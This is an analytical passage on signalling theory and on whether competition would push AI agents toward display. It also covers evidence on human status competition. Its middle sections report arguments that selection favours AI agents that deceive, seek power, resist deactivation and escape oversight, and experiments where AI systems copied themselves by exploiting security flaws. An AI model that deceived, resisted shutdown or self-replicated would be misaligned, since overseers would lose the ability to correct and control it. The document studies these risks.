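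In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea to explain animal ornaments. He rejected Fisher's runaway and argued that a peacock's tail is a handicap that tests the male's quality. Only a high-quality male can survive with a long tail, so a female who picks one can be sure of his quality. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes how three early mathematical models failed to support this proposal. One difficulty was that the offspring inherit the handicap too. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favor males with one leg and one eye.

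Zahavi proposed a different mechanism in 1977, in which males adjust their displays to their condition. Alan Grafen modeled it in 1990. In his model, as in Spence's, the same increase in display burdens a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, so better males display more and females judge them correctly. Grafen thought this vindicated Zahavi's original principle and wrote that "persuasive signalling necessarily involves waste, as only costs enforce honesty".

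*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honesty doesn't require waste. In its simplest counterexample, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one for free, but exaggerating kills it, so every animal signals its true quality at no cost. Less drastic penalties can also bring the cost of honest signals as close to zero as one likes, if exaggerating raises the cost sharply enough. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) generalized the result to show that an honest signal can have any cost, even a negative one, meaning that it benefits the sender whether or not anyone responds. Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's model but deny that it supports the handicap principle, because the males in it invest efficiently in display and waste nothing.

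The same correction applies to Spence's workers. Suppose they just state their productivity, and the employer catches a fraction d of false claims and imposes a fine f on each. A less productive worker can expect 2 − df if she lies and 1 if she doesn't, so she tells the truth if df is greater than 1. If the employer catches one lie in ten, the fine has to exceed 10. More productive workers then pay nothing to make their claim, and the only remaining cost is checking.

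Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows to explain why some signals are costly and others are not. A male sparrow's black bib shows how well he fights and takes very little to grow. Other sparrows can test him by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen can't check a male's genes before she mates, so she can't punish a cheat. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to be costly except where the two sides' interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim.

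Punishment may keep signals honest for longer than the difficulty of producing them does. Selection favors animals that find easier ways to produce a display, and an easier display may no longer distinguish high-quality animals from low-quality ones. Receivers control how severe punishment is and have little reason to make it milder. However, honest birds get into harmful fights when others misread their bibs. If the same is true of people and AI agents, the signals most at risk are those that are believable only because they take effort to produce, since AI can remove much of that effort.

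### Claims that cost nothing

Cheap talk can convey part of the truth if the two sides' interests don't differ too much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The receiver does better in the best equilibrium when their preferences are more alike.

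Suppose a tool's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller wants the buyer to overestimate it by 0.1. Exact figures would be useless, because every seller would add 0.1. But two words can work: "basic" for tools below 0.3 and "good" for the rest. The buyer then estimates 0.15 for a basic tool and 0.65 for a good one. A seller whose tool is exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so she has no preference. Sellers with worse tools prefer "basic" and sellers with better ones prefer "good". If sellers want an overestimate of only 0.01, up to seven words can work. If they want 0.25 or more, the buyer can learn nothing about quality from the seller's words.

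Sellers who only want to be chosen have a stronger incentive to exaggerate, since they want buyers to rate their products as highly as possible, whatever the truth. Suppose half of all tools are reliable, and at first only their sellers call them "reliable". Buyers believe the claim, so the other sellers start making it too, and a tool described as reliable then has only an even chance of being so. The honest sellers switch to "exceptionally reliable", and the others copy that as well. No seller ever has to drop out, because the stronger claim is just as easy to make.

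Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) show in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that whenever a speaker cares only about what the listener does, every message she uses must bring her the same payoff, since otherwise she would switch to the one that brought more. If a seller has one product and gains from every increase in the buyer's estimate of it, every message she uses must leave the buyer with the same estimate, so her words can't change what the buyer expects. The theory doesn't predict how extravagant those words will be, because listings full of superlatives are as uninformative as listings left almost blank.

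Some information can still get through. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a seller with several products who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer takes. She can credibly say which one is best, but buyers have no reason to believe her praise of the whole range.

Even a biased adviser can be partly credible. In another of their examples, a think tank knows which of two reforms is good, and a lawmaker considers both equally likely. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if its chance of being good is at least three quarters. The think tank values the first reform at 1, the second at 2 and no reform at 0, so it would always recommend the second if the lawmaker believed everything it said. But if it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and also in a third of the cases where the first is good, a recommended second reform has a chance of exactly three quarters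 of being good. The lawmaker is then indifferent between adopting it and doing nothing, and can decide by tossing a coin. This gives the think tank 1 on average, the same as recommending the first reform, so making its favorite recommendation less informative has removed its incentive to lie.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines claims that speakers can falsify only at some loss to themselves. These fall between claims that can be falsified at no loss and claims that cannot be false. A small example shows how such claims can inflate without losing information. Suppose a seller gains 1 for every unit by which the buyer's estimate rises, and loses kx²/2 in effort or worry by exaggerating by x units. If buyers subtract a fixed amount from every claim, each seller exaggerates until one more unit would lose her as much as she gains from it, which happens at x = 1/k. Buyers who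 expect this subtract 1/k and recover the truth. Nobody gains from the exaggeration, but a seller who stopped would look worse than she is, because buyers would still subtract 1/k from her claim.

Each seller in this example loses 1/(2k), so the waste rises as exaggeration gets easier. At k = 1 she exaggerates by 1 and loses 0.5, and at k = 0.1 she exaggerates by 10 and loses 5. If the rating scale has a maximum, the best sellers all claim the top score and buyers can no longer tell them apart. If exaggeration carries no penalty, the claims are cheap talk again and the seller wastes nothing.

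### Contests for a fixed prize

A contest can consume a great deal even when no one is trying to deceive anyone. In a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend and doesn't get the money back if she loses. Her chance of winning is her share of all the spending. If she spends x and the others together spend Y, her expected profit is

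Vx/(x + Y) − x

She increases x until the last unit she spends adds exactly one unit to her expected winnings:

VY/(x + Y)² = 1

If the rivals are identical, Y = (n − 1)x, so each spends (n − 1)V/n². Their total spending is

(n − 1)V/n

Two sellers competing for a $1,000 contract therefore spend $500 between them. Ten sellers spend $900 in total, and each can expect a profit of only $10. If they all cut their spending by 90%, each would have the same chance of winning as before.

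This spending is a waste only if it does nothing for the buyer, so money that goes into a better product isn't wasted in the same way. When the sellers are equally good, the buyer also learns nothing from the contest, because they all spend the same. If one of two sellers can produce the same display at half the cost, she wins two times in three, and total spending falls to $444. Sellers spend more when buyers are more responsive. In the basic model, a seller who doubles her spending doubles her odds of winning against a given rival. If doubling her spending quadrupled her odds, two equal sellers would spend the whole $1,000 between them.

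These figures hold if each seller maximizes her own profit. Sellers spend more if they instead copy whichever of them earned more. Suppose two sellers each spend $250, and one raises her spending to $500. Her chance of winning rises to two thirds, and her expected profit falls from $250 to $167. But her rival's expected profit falls further, to $83, so sellers copy the bigger spender. Copying stops favoring extra display only when each spends $500, at which point their combined spending equals the entire prize.

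Sellers who spend $500 each behave as if winning were worth $2,000. A population could therefore come to act as though it valued winning for its own sake, even though spending that much brings no profit. This happens only if rivals copy each other within the same small contest. In a large population of many separate pairs, the bigger spender gains nothing by hurting her own rival, because sellers in other pairs still earn $250 and others copy them instead. Even in the small contest, a learned habit of heavy spending would produce the same behavior as a desire to win.

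In a contest, unlike in a runaway, the value of the prize limits total spending. More rivals bring spending closer to that limit, which rises only if the prize becomes more valuable.

### Signals that wear out

In the models so far, a display keeps its role once the market settles. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates populations in which signals can also lose their effect. Its 1,800 agents could send any of 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. The signals had no built-in meaning and no connection to any hidden quality. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for each signal on whether to cooperate with an agent that sent it.

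In each generation, the agents met in random pairs, exchanged signals and played one round of a game. Agents with higher payoffs, after a deduction for their signals, were more likely to have offspring, and occasional mutations changed both signals and responses. The main simulations ran for 100,000 generations.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Defecting always earned more in a single round, yet some cooperation survived. A signal that happened to elicit cooperation spread among the agents. Once it was common, agents who defected against its senders did well and multiplied, so it stopped eliciting cooperation and another signal took over, and this cycle kept repeating. The most common outcome was one agent cooperating and the other defecting.

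The snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better response to a defector, gave similar results, but the stag hunt did not. Two cooperators in the stag hunt earned 5 each, and an agent who defected against a cooperator earned only 3, so agents had no incentive to exploit a cooperative signal. The population reached almost complete cooperation and settled on a small set of signals that took little from the sender's payoff.

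Signals that took fewer resources to send had some advantage in all three games. But a signal's net return, including the cooperation it attracted, was often a better predictor of how common it became than the resources needed to send it. Signals that took many resources could therefore spread without showing that their senders were strong or honest.

Agents in this model inherit both their signals and their responses, so a signal and a preference for it could in principle spread together, as in Fisher's runaway process. In the prisoner's dilemma, the preference can't spread with the signal because an agent earns more by defecting against a popular signal than by rewarding it. This has a similar effect to a large fitness penalty for being choosy in the runaway equations. Buyers of AI tools who favored a fashionable phrase would face a similar penalty if buyers who ignored it got better tools.

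Abolhasani and colleagues tested their explanation with simplified equations that tracked only population averages. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma died out in these equations, but survived when the researchers added a bonus for rare signals, which represents the period before exploiters catch up. Because they tuned the size of the bonus separately for each game, the exercise shows that protecting rare signals can sustain cooperation, but doesn't show how strong that protection is in the full simulation.

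The model could not produce a runaway, because no signal could grow beyond its fixed cost. It also left out reputation, since agents responded only to the signal in front of them. Abolhasani and colleagues consider the model most relevant to badges, styles and ways of speaking that matter because of how others respond to them. They think honest signaling better explains displays that reflect stable differences in quality.

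When signals are replaced over time, agents are unlikely to stay attached to any one of them, because those that keep using an old signal lose out once it stops working. An interest in whatever currently impresses others could last longer. If that interest became an end in itself, an observer who tracked only one signal would see that signal disappear and might wrongly conclude that the population had stopped caring about display.

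### Telling the patterns apart

A single market can contain several of these patterns. An AI seller might write a free description, pay for advertising and take a difficult test, and each needs a different model. Rising display is weak evidence for any one pattern, since it can occur early in almost all of them.

Changing the market would be more informative. Adding equally good rivals raises total spending in a contest, but in Spence's example, the range of education requirements that separate more productive workers from less productive ones doesn't depend on the number of workers. Checking claims and penalizing false ones should make cheap talk informative. If buyers' tastes stay fixed while displays grow, runaway selection isn't causing the growth.

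| Model | Cost of display | What the chooser learns | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signals | From nothing to nearly the whole gain from being chosen | True quality, if cheating costs more than it brings | A stable standard, which may be higher than necessary |
| Cheap talk | None for the speaker; the chooser bears the cost of bad choices | Little or nothing about overall quality, but sometimes which option is best | Claims that no longer affect the choice |
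| Contest | (n − 1)/n of the prize among equal rivals | Nothing if the rivals are equal | Steady spending, limited by the value of the prize |
| Turnover | Limited by the cooperation a signal attracts | How others currently treat the signal, not hidden quality | Constant replacement, or a few cheap signals if exploitation doesn't pay |
| Runaway selection | Rises with taste until something stops it | Possibly nothing | Extreme displays and extreme tastes |

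## Arguments over whether AI populations would evolve toward display

Which of these patterns appears among AI agents will depend on what determines which agents multiply. In an early argument about this, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) feared that competition among advanced minds would eliminate play, art and even consciousness, and asked whether a need to show off might preserve them.

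Bostrom's example is a population of uploads (human minds running as software) that compete for work. They outsource arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives to specialist modules, because uploads that do everything themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

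People dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties. One evolutionary explanation is that these activities advertise qualities that others can't observe directly, such as health, resources or good allies. If advanced minds also needed to advertise, these activities might survive because they would be useful. Bostrom doubted this because reproduction may be asexual, auditing may replace display, and many displays are worthless anyway.

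### Bostrom's three doubts

Much of the flamboyance in nature comes from courtship, whereas uploads and AI systems could multiply by copying themselves, without mates. But an upload has to pay for the hardware its copies run on, and if it earns the money by working for others, customers still choose which uploads can multiply. Mating links taste to display by pairing choosers with displayers, but it also weakens that link by reshuffling genes. Copying does neither, so asexual reproduction need not prevent runaway selection for display.

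Auditing is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Bostrom points out that professional lenders rely on bank statements and ownership certificates more than on designer suits and Rolex watches. In the future, auditing firms might inspect a client and certify that it has the qualities it claims. The certificate would still be hard to fake, but an honest client could send it using few resources. This counts against all costly signaling, since someone who can verify a quality has no reason to demand waste as proof.

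However, auditing helps only choosers who use a display to judge some other quality. A peahen that simply likes long tails would have no use for a test of the male's health, just as a buyer who likes grand prose for its own sake would have no use for an audit. Good auditing could therefore end wasteful proofs of quality without stopping Fisher's runaway.

The doubt about worthless displays concerns their value and gives no reason to think display would be rare. Bostrom asks whether future signals would resemble the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. His example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which competing chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth. The doubt matters to Bostrom because he is looking for something that would preserve what is good in life, and a potlatch among machines wouldn't. Under the hypothesis that display could spread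 and do harm, worthless displays would make the outcome worse.

Bostrom's scenario of endless drudgery is a stronger objection than any of the three, because agents that waste resources should lose to agents that don't. Whether they do depends on how much whoever chooses between the agents favors display. Suppose agents multiply in proportion to their earnings minus their spending on display, and half of them start out spending 5% of their earnings that way. If display attracts no extra business, their share of the population falls from 50% to 7% after 50 rounds of copying. If it attracts 10% more business, their share rises to 90%.

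### Competition and selfishness

A broader version of Bostrom's worry is called value erosion, a term that EA Forum's *Value erosion* traces to Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020). The concern is that countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values could spread by outcompeting the rest. In a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that once one group has an advantage, the others either adopt what gave it that advantage or lose their resources to that group. The difference matters for values because a modest seller that takes up boasting to survive may drop it as soon as it can, but if boastful sellers have replaced the modest ones, there may be nobody left in the market who would want to stop.

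Dan Hendrycks makes the most detailed case that such pressure will shape AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that agents vary because companies and militaries give them different goals and constraints, and that they inherit traits because organizations with weaker designs copy stronger ones. The agents that help their owners beat rivals then spread. Human oversight declines because an agent that has needed no correction for months is cheaper to run without a supervisor, and organizations that keep supervising fall behind their competitors.

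Hendrycks expects selfish agents to win because loose constraints leave them more options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that would benefit it and nobody would notice. By the same reasoning, a seller willing to exaggerate can still be honest when honesty sells better. Hendrycks expects successful agents to deceive, seek power and resist deactivation. Some may also "take on human traits to appeal to our compassion". That would be a display in the full sense, because it would be aimed at the people who choose whether to switch a system off.

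The argument about options leaves out the value of being unable to lie. If the firm in the hiring game knew that Sally could not lie, an able Sally would get the demanding job without earning a certificate. Agents with strict and visible constraints could win business for the same reason. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore applies best where customers can't tell which constraints an agent has.

The argument also supports fewer conclusions about motives than the word "selfish" suggests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system that helps people build smarter but less understandable successors is selfish regardless of its goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the two populations, likewise defines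 alignment by behavior and its effects on reproduction, leaving out internal objectives. Arguments of this kind can support the claim that showy agents would multiply, but they can't establish that the agents would want to be showy.

### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, small undirected changes arise in separate lines of descent, and nobody guides the outcome. AI systems, by contrast, often change through large redesigns, and companies take ideas from one another, so the lines of descent mix. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before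 they make it, and they decide which versions to keep.

One of these differences, that features can pass freely between lineages, matters less for display than for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that such copying weakens natural selection. But fashions spread through copying between lineages, and in Boyd and Richerson's model of the oversized yams it drove the runaway. Boudry and Friederich themselves name fads among the things that mindless copying can produce.

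Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AI systems with domestic animals, which they define as those whose reproduction humans control. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs, but breeders have produced many meek and obedient ones, because aggressive dogs are often killed or prevented from breeding. The result depends on what the breeder wants. Breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality, so Boudry and Friederich warn against assuming that "domesticated" means "safe".

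Boudry and Friederich discuss domestication as an argument about aggression. It is much less reassuring about display, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature "cares nothing for appearances, except in so far as they may be useful". In show dogs, for example, the usual account, which *Dog domestication, from the fierce to the feisty* outlines, is that intensive breeding in the Victorian era favored large round eyes, short snouts and floppy ears. Pugs and bulldogs have trouble breathing because of the flat faces their owners admire.

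A pug's flat face meets three of the four conditions for drift toward display. People select for it, it becomes more common, and it harms the dog without indicating good health. It doesn't meet the fourth condition, which concerns values, because a pug doesn't want a short snout. But breeding can also shape behavior, and an AI model's displays are mostly behavior. If developers keep the versions that users find most charming, they may end up with a model that has a stable disposition to charm. The comparison with dogs can't show whether that disposition is a habit or a value.

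Recent research also weakens the link between domestication and foresight. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, and find that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe how researchers have moved from theories of rapid, deliberate domestication to theories of slow, largely unconscious processes. If early farmers changed plants and animals without meaning to, AI developers and users could do the same to models. Controlling the copying does not guarantee the wanted result, as the falling accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market showed.

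One objection to Boudry and Friederich is that a clever AI system could work out what humans are selecting for and hide its real aims. They reply that this is circular, because a system would hide its aims only if it were already selfish. That reply doesn't apply to display, which can spread without a hidden aim. A seller may accidentally overstate a program's merits, and the description will still spread if buyers prefer it and other sellers copy it.

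### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels ask when AI systems could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

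In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry examines the examples given by Müller and colleagues. One is Tierra, a digital ecosystem whose programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human oversight. It has produced parasites, deception and arms races. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry calls it breeding, because the agents reproduce largely according to their scores on programming tests that humans chose.

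Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is misleading. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that animal breeding selected for traits that left humans in control of reproduction, such as a different coat or more milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. Boudry replies that chess programs have not become harder to control after decades of selection for stronger play.

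Imperfect control can also make a population harder to manage, because it favors whatever the controls miss, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose a marketplace has 100 boastful listings, and its filter recognizes the style of 99 of them. On each pass, it deletes nine in ten of the boasts it recognizes. After three passes, there is a 91% chance that the only boastful listing left is the one the filter can't recognize. The filter has worked well unless other sellers copy that listing, which would bring boasting back in a form the filter never catches.

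The part of the exchange closest to display is about who selects AI models after a company releases them. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that a firm may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement, virality or evasion of filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only by people with bad intentions, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes for maximum appeal. He adds that having many breeders with different preferences makes it less likely that all AI systems will turn out the same, just as dog breeds have diverged.

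Calling this breeding or ecology makes little difference to the hypothesis about display. In Boudry's cigarette example, buyers already favor appeal, companies make more of what sells, and users are harmed. The example doesn't include any change in the product's own goals. Human control over copying doesn't prevent AI systems from evolving toward display, because the people in control have tastes too. This limits the usual remedies. Bostrom thought that a single decision-making power at the top of the world order might be needed to steer evolution, and Müller and colleagues want complete, centralized human control over AI reproduction. Either arrangement could keep AI systems from multiplying unchecked and still select them for charm.

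A true ecosystem might even favor less display. A program that survives by copying itself onto other people's computers needs processing time and benefits from escaping notice, so selection should favor camouflage. Display would help only once such programs began to choose one another as trading partners or allies. It therefore looks more likely in an ordinary market, where people still own the agents but the agents increasingly make the choices, than in a true ecosystem, the scenario that worries Müller and colleagues most.

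PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism in July, together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behavior, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security flaws. They don't attribute these abilities to evolution, but they think the abilities could allow a shift from breeding to an ecosystem.

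Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that AI breeders may see only the surface, but he notes that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That may be reassuring about obedience, which an owner can observe every day. It is less reassuring about display, because selecting for appearance is how breeders produced dogs that look splendid but struggle to breathe.

Boudry's deeper objection is that current AI systems don't want anything. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and belong to a coherent self, from the narrow targets people give machines. He thinks language models only appear to deceive, because their future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. If he is right, no current model could value display.

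This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he wrote that deception seems to reduce a model's fitness because companies retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. The same process can favor deception that companies don't detect. It could also favor flattery and polish, which users often reward. Boudry's account of goals is also stricter than the question about display requires, since an agent could meet the condition about values without any drive to survive.

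### Observations that would favor each side

Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues, and Boudry all regard uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AI as dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close such evolution is. Hendrycks thinks selection is already at work in the AI market, Müller and colleagues think an ecosystem may soon emerge, and Boudry thinks AI remains fully domesticated.

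Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to make the dispute measurable. They would check five properties of a deployed system:

- whether it can start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything rewrites or recombines them
- whether rewards, engagement or sales select among the variants
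- whether it can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each agent's lineage. These records would support Boudry if a person or company had approved nearly every copy, and Müller and colleagues if agents had started and paid for a growing share of copies on their own.

If Boudry is right, retraining that selects against an unwanted trait should make it rarer in later releases, even on tests that the developers never used. If the trait disappears only from the developers' own tests, the concern about judging by outward behavior is justified. For deception to evolve, Boudry argues, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be both inherited and useful in the environment where selection happens. Researchers could apply the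 same demanding standard to display.

Researchers could also check whether displays converge. Boudry expects breeders with different wishes to produce different kinds of AI. If agents bred by banks, newspapers and online shops all came to flatter in the same way, that would count against his view, though a taste common to most people could also cause the convergence. A cleaner comparison would start two markets with identical agents, one with human buyers and one with AI buyers, and have experimenters copy the best sellers in each for many rounds, as breeders would. If the agents in the market with AI buyers drifted toward displays that people found pointless, human control over copying would not have been enough to keep displays in line with human taste.

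## Human evidence on positional goods

Economists have measured some of the harm people do to themselves by competing through display. Much of the evidence concerns positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch argued that economic growth can give everyone more food and clothing, but can't give everyone a top job or the house with the best view. As people get richer, they compete harder for such things, and much of the extra effort cancels out.

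Some of the harm comes from scarcity. Suppose 100 families want houses near a good school that has room for 20 children. If one family raises its bid, another has to match it or send its child elsewhere, even if neither cares about status. Comparison can also do harm where nothing is scarce, as when a neighbor's new car makes an old one look shabby. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank considers John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Hurt feelings alone might not meet that test, but Frank argues that many positional goods also impose large economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them.

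Competition driven by scarcity has different implications for value drift than competition driven by comparison with others. A family bidding for a house near a school may want only access to the school, whereas replacing a working car because of the neighbors seems to reflect a desire for status, or at least for relief from feeling outdone.

### Hypothetical choices

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income.

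The answers depended on the good. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main results in *Mea Culpa*. Physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey, and vacation time was the least. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional, and age, gender and income made no significant difference. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) repeated the exercise in France with mostly similar results.

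Respondents who give up $50,000 in a hypothetical choice lose no actual money, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would do. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects these answers outright. It concludes from new surveys and evidence on actual choices that people care about their real income, not their relative income.

Even sincere answers don't show why people prefer a higher rank. Someone who earns twice as much as everyone else can outbid them for a house near a good school, so she might choose the higher rank for what it lets her buy, without valuing rank itself.

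### Neighbors of lottery winners

Lotteries allow a better test, because chance decides who gets richer. Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to participants who live there. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) found that most winners got rid of the BMW, but the prizes had substantial effects on the people around them. According to figures the economist Chris Blattman quotes from an earlier version of the study, having an immediate neighbor win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by nearly 7 percentage points and made its main car half a year newer on average.

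The neighbors may have bought cars for reasons other than envy. A reader of Blattman's blog wondered whether they had bought the winners' unwanted BMWs at a discount. Neighbors also learn from one another which cars are good. *Interpersonal Effects in Consumption* examined car purchases by all residents of two Finnish provinces and found that people were strongly influenced by what their nearest neighbors had recently bought. Most of the evidence pointed to shared information rather than envy.

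*Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2018) examined a more serious consequence, bankruptcy. It matched 7,377 lottery wins in one Canadian province with bankruptcies in the same postal codes, which contain a median of 13 households. The study compared large wins with small ones because places with lottery winners may differ from places without them. A win of C$29,229, the median annual income in the sample, raised bankruptcies among the winner's neighbors by 6.59% over the next three years, or about one extra bankruptcy for every 33 such wins. Prize size had no significant relationship to bankruptcies in the years before the win, as expected if prize sizes were random.

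When the win was larger, neighbors who later went bankrupt had more valuable houses and cars, but not more valuable furniture or other less visible possessions. This is consistent with spending for display. However, these neighbors also held more in risky securities, so some may have got into financial trouble by trying to catch up in wealth rather than by showing off.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?* (2016), reported a 2.4% rise in neighbors' bankruptcies for each additional C$1,000 in winnings. If that rate held for larger prizes, a C$29,229 win would raise bankruptcies by about 70%. The version published in 2020 also reports that larger wins increase neighbors' borrowing and bankruptcies.

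### Paying for a card that others notice

The lottery studies infer a concern for status from what people buy, but a person may buy a car for many reasons. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, separated status from usefulness in an experiment with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally went to only 10% of its card customers. Callers reached 835 holders of the ordinary gold card and offered each of them the full platinum benefits for an extra $26 a year. Among those offered the benefits on a platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the same benefits on a new gold card.

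Bursztyn and colleagues estimate, under several assumptions, that the average customer valued the card's status at $15.50 a year. The sales pitch may have contributed to the difference, because callers told only the people offered a platinum card, "I'm sure everybody will notice the difference when they see it".

In a second experiment, the bank offered existing platinum customers a "diamond" card. Apart from costing about $3 more a year, it differed from the platinum card only in its design and in being reserved for the bank's top customers. Of 51 customers who heard just the offer, 11 said yes. The callers told another 42 that the bank had recently lowered the income requirement for the platinum card from $35,500 to $21,300, and 17 of them said yes. The platinum card kept the same benefits, but it no longer distinguished its owner as well. A difference this large would arise by chance about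 7% of the time, so the result needs a larger replication. The callers also reminded the second group that lower-income customers couldn't get the diamond card, which may have made it more attractive regardless of the change to the platinum card.

### Tutoring, saving and their social costs

These experiments involve small sums. Much larger estimates of the cost of status competition come from South Korea and China, but they rely more on economic models.

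South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022. Families there spend an average of 9.2% of their income per child on education, much of it on private cram schools called hagwons, which some teenagers attend until midnight. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) propose that parents compare their children with other people's, so each family has to spend more to keep up, and some have fewer children because each one is so expensive.

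Kim and colleagues base the empirical part of their argument on curfews. Korean provinces banned late-night classes at different times, which mainly affected rich families because poorer children rarely attended that late. Kim and colleagues could check whether poorer families spent less on tutoring when rich families around them had to cut back. They found that a 10% fall in tutoring spending by the richest 15% reduced tutoring's share of poorer families' spending by about half a percentage point. That share averaged 6%, so poorer families cut back by about a twelfth.

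This estimate is fragile. The curfews tended to start in the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate from national trends. When the researchers controlled for the year, the estimate stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant.

The effect on births comes from a model. A parent with n children gets satisfaction from them equal to

ϕ(n) log(h − χH)

Here h is the child's human capital (roughly, future earning ability), H is the benchmark that other people's children set, χ is the strength of the comparison, and ϕ(n) rises with the number of children. Kim and colleagues chose χ = 0.078 and the other parameters so that the model would reproduce the tutoring spillover and other facts about Korean families.

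If the benchmark H is 1 and a child is also at 1, a small gain in the child's human capital is worth 1/(1 − 0.078), or about 1.08, times ϕ(n). Without comparison it would be worth ϕ(n), so comparison makes the gain 8% more valuable. For a child at half the benchmark, comparison makes it 18% more valuable. Poorer parents' children tend to be further behind, so these parents feel the most pressure to spend. Comparison also lowers the satisfaction they get from a child of any given ability. When Kim and colleagues removed comparison from the model, fertility rose by 28%, and childlessness in the poorest fifth of families fell from 5% to less than 1%.

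The curfew data can't confirm these figures. Most parents of the middle-school students in the data had already finished having children, so the researchers didn't estimate an effect on births. The figure has also changed as the model has developed, and was 15% in the April 2022 draft and 16% in another early draft. The direction of the effect therefore seems more credible than its size.

The model also can't show that parents value rank, because Kim and colleagues got similar results from a version in which parents simply want their children to get one of a limited number of college places. Those parents, like the 100 families bidding for houses near a school, could compete without caring about status. Tutoring also adds to children's skills, so it isn't purely display.

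Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) have since applied the idea of comparison between parents to more countries. If the idea holds there, a special Korean enthusiasm for education would be a less likely explanation.

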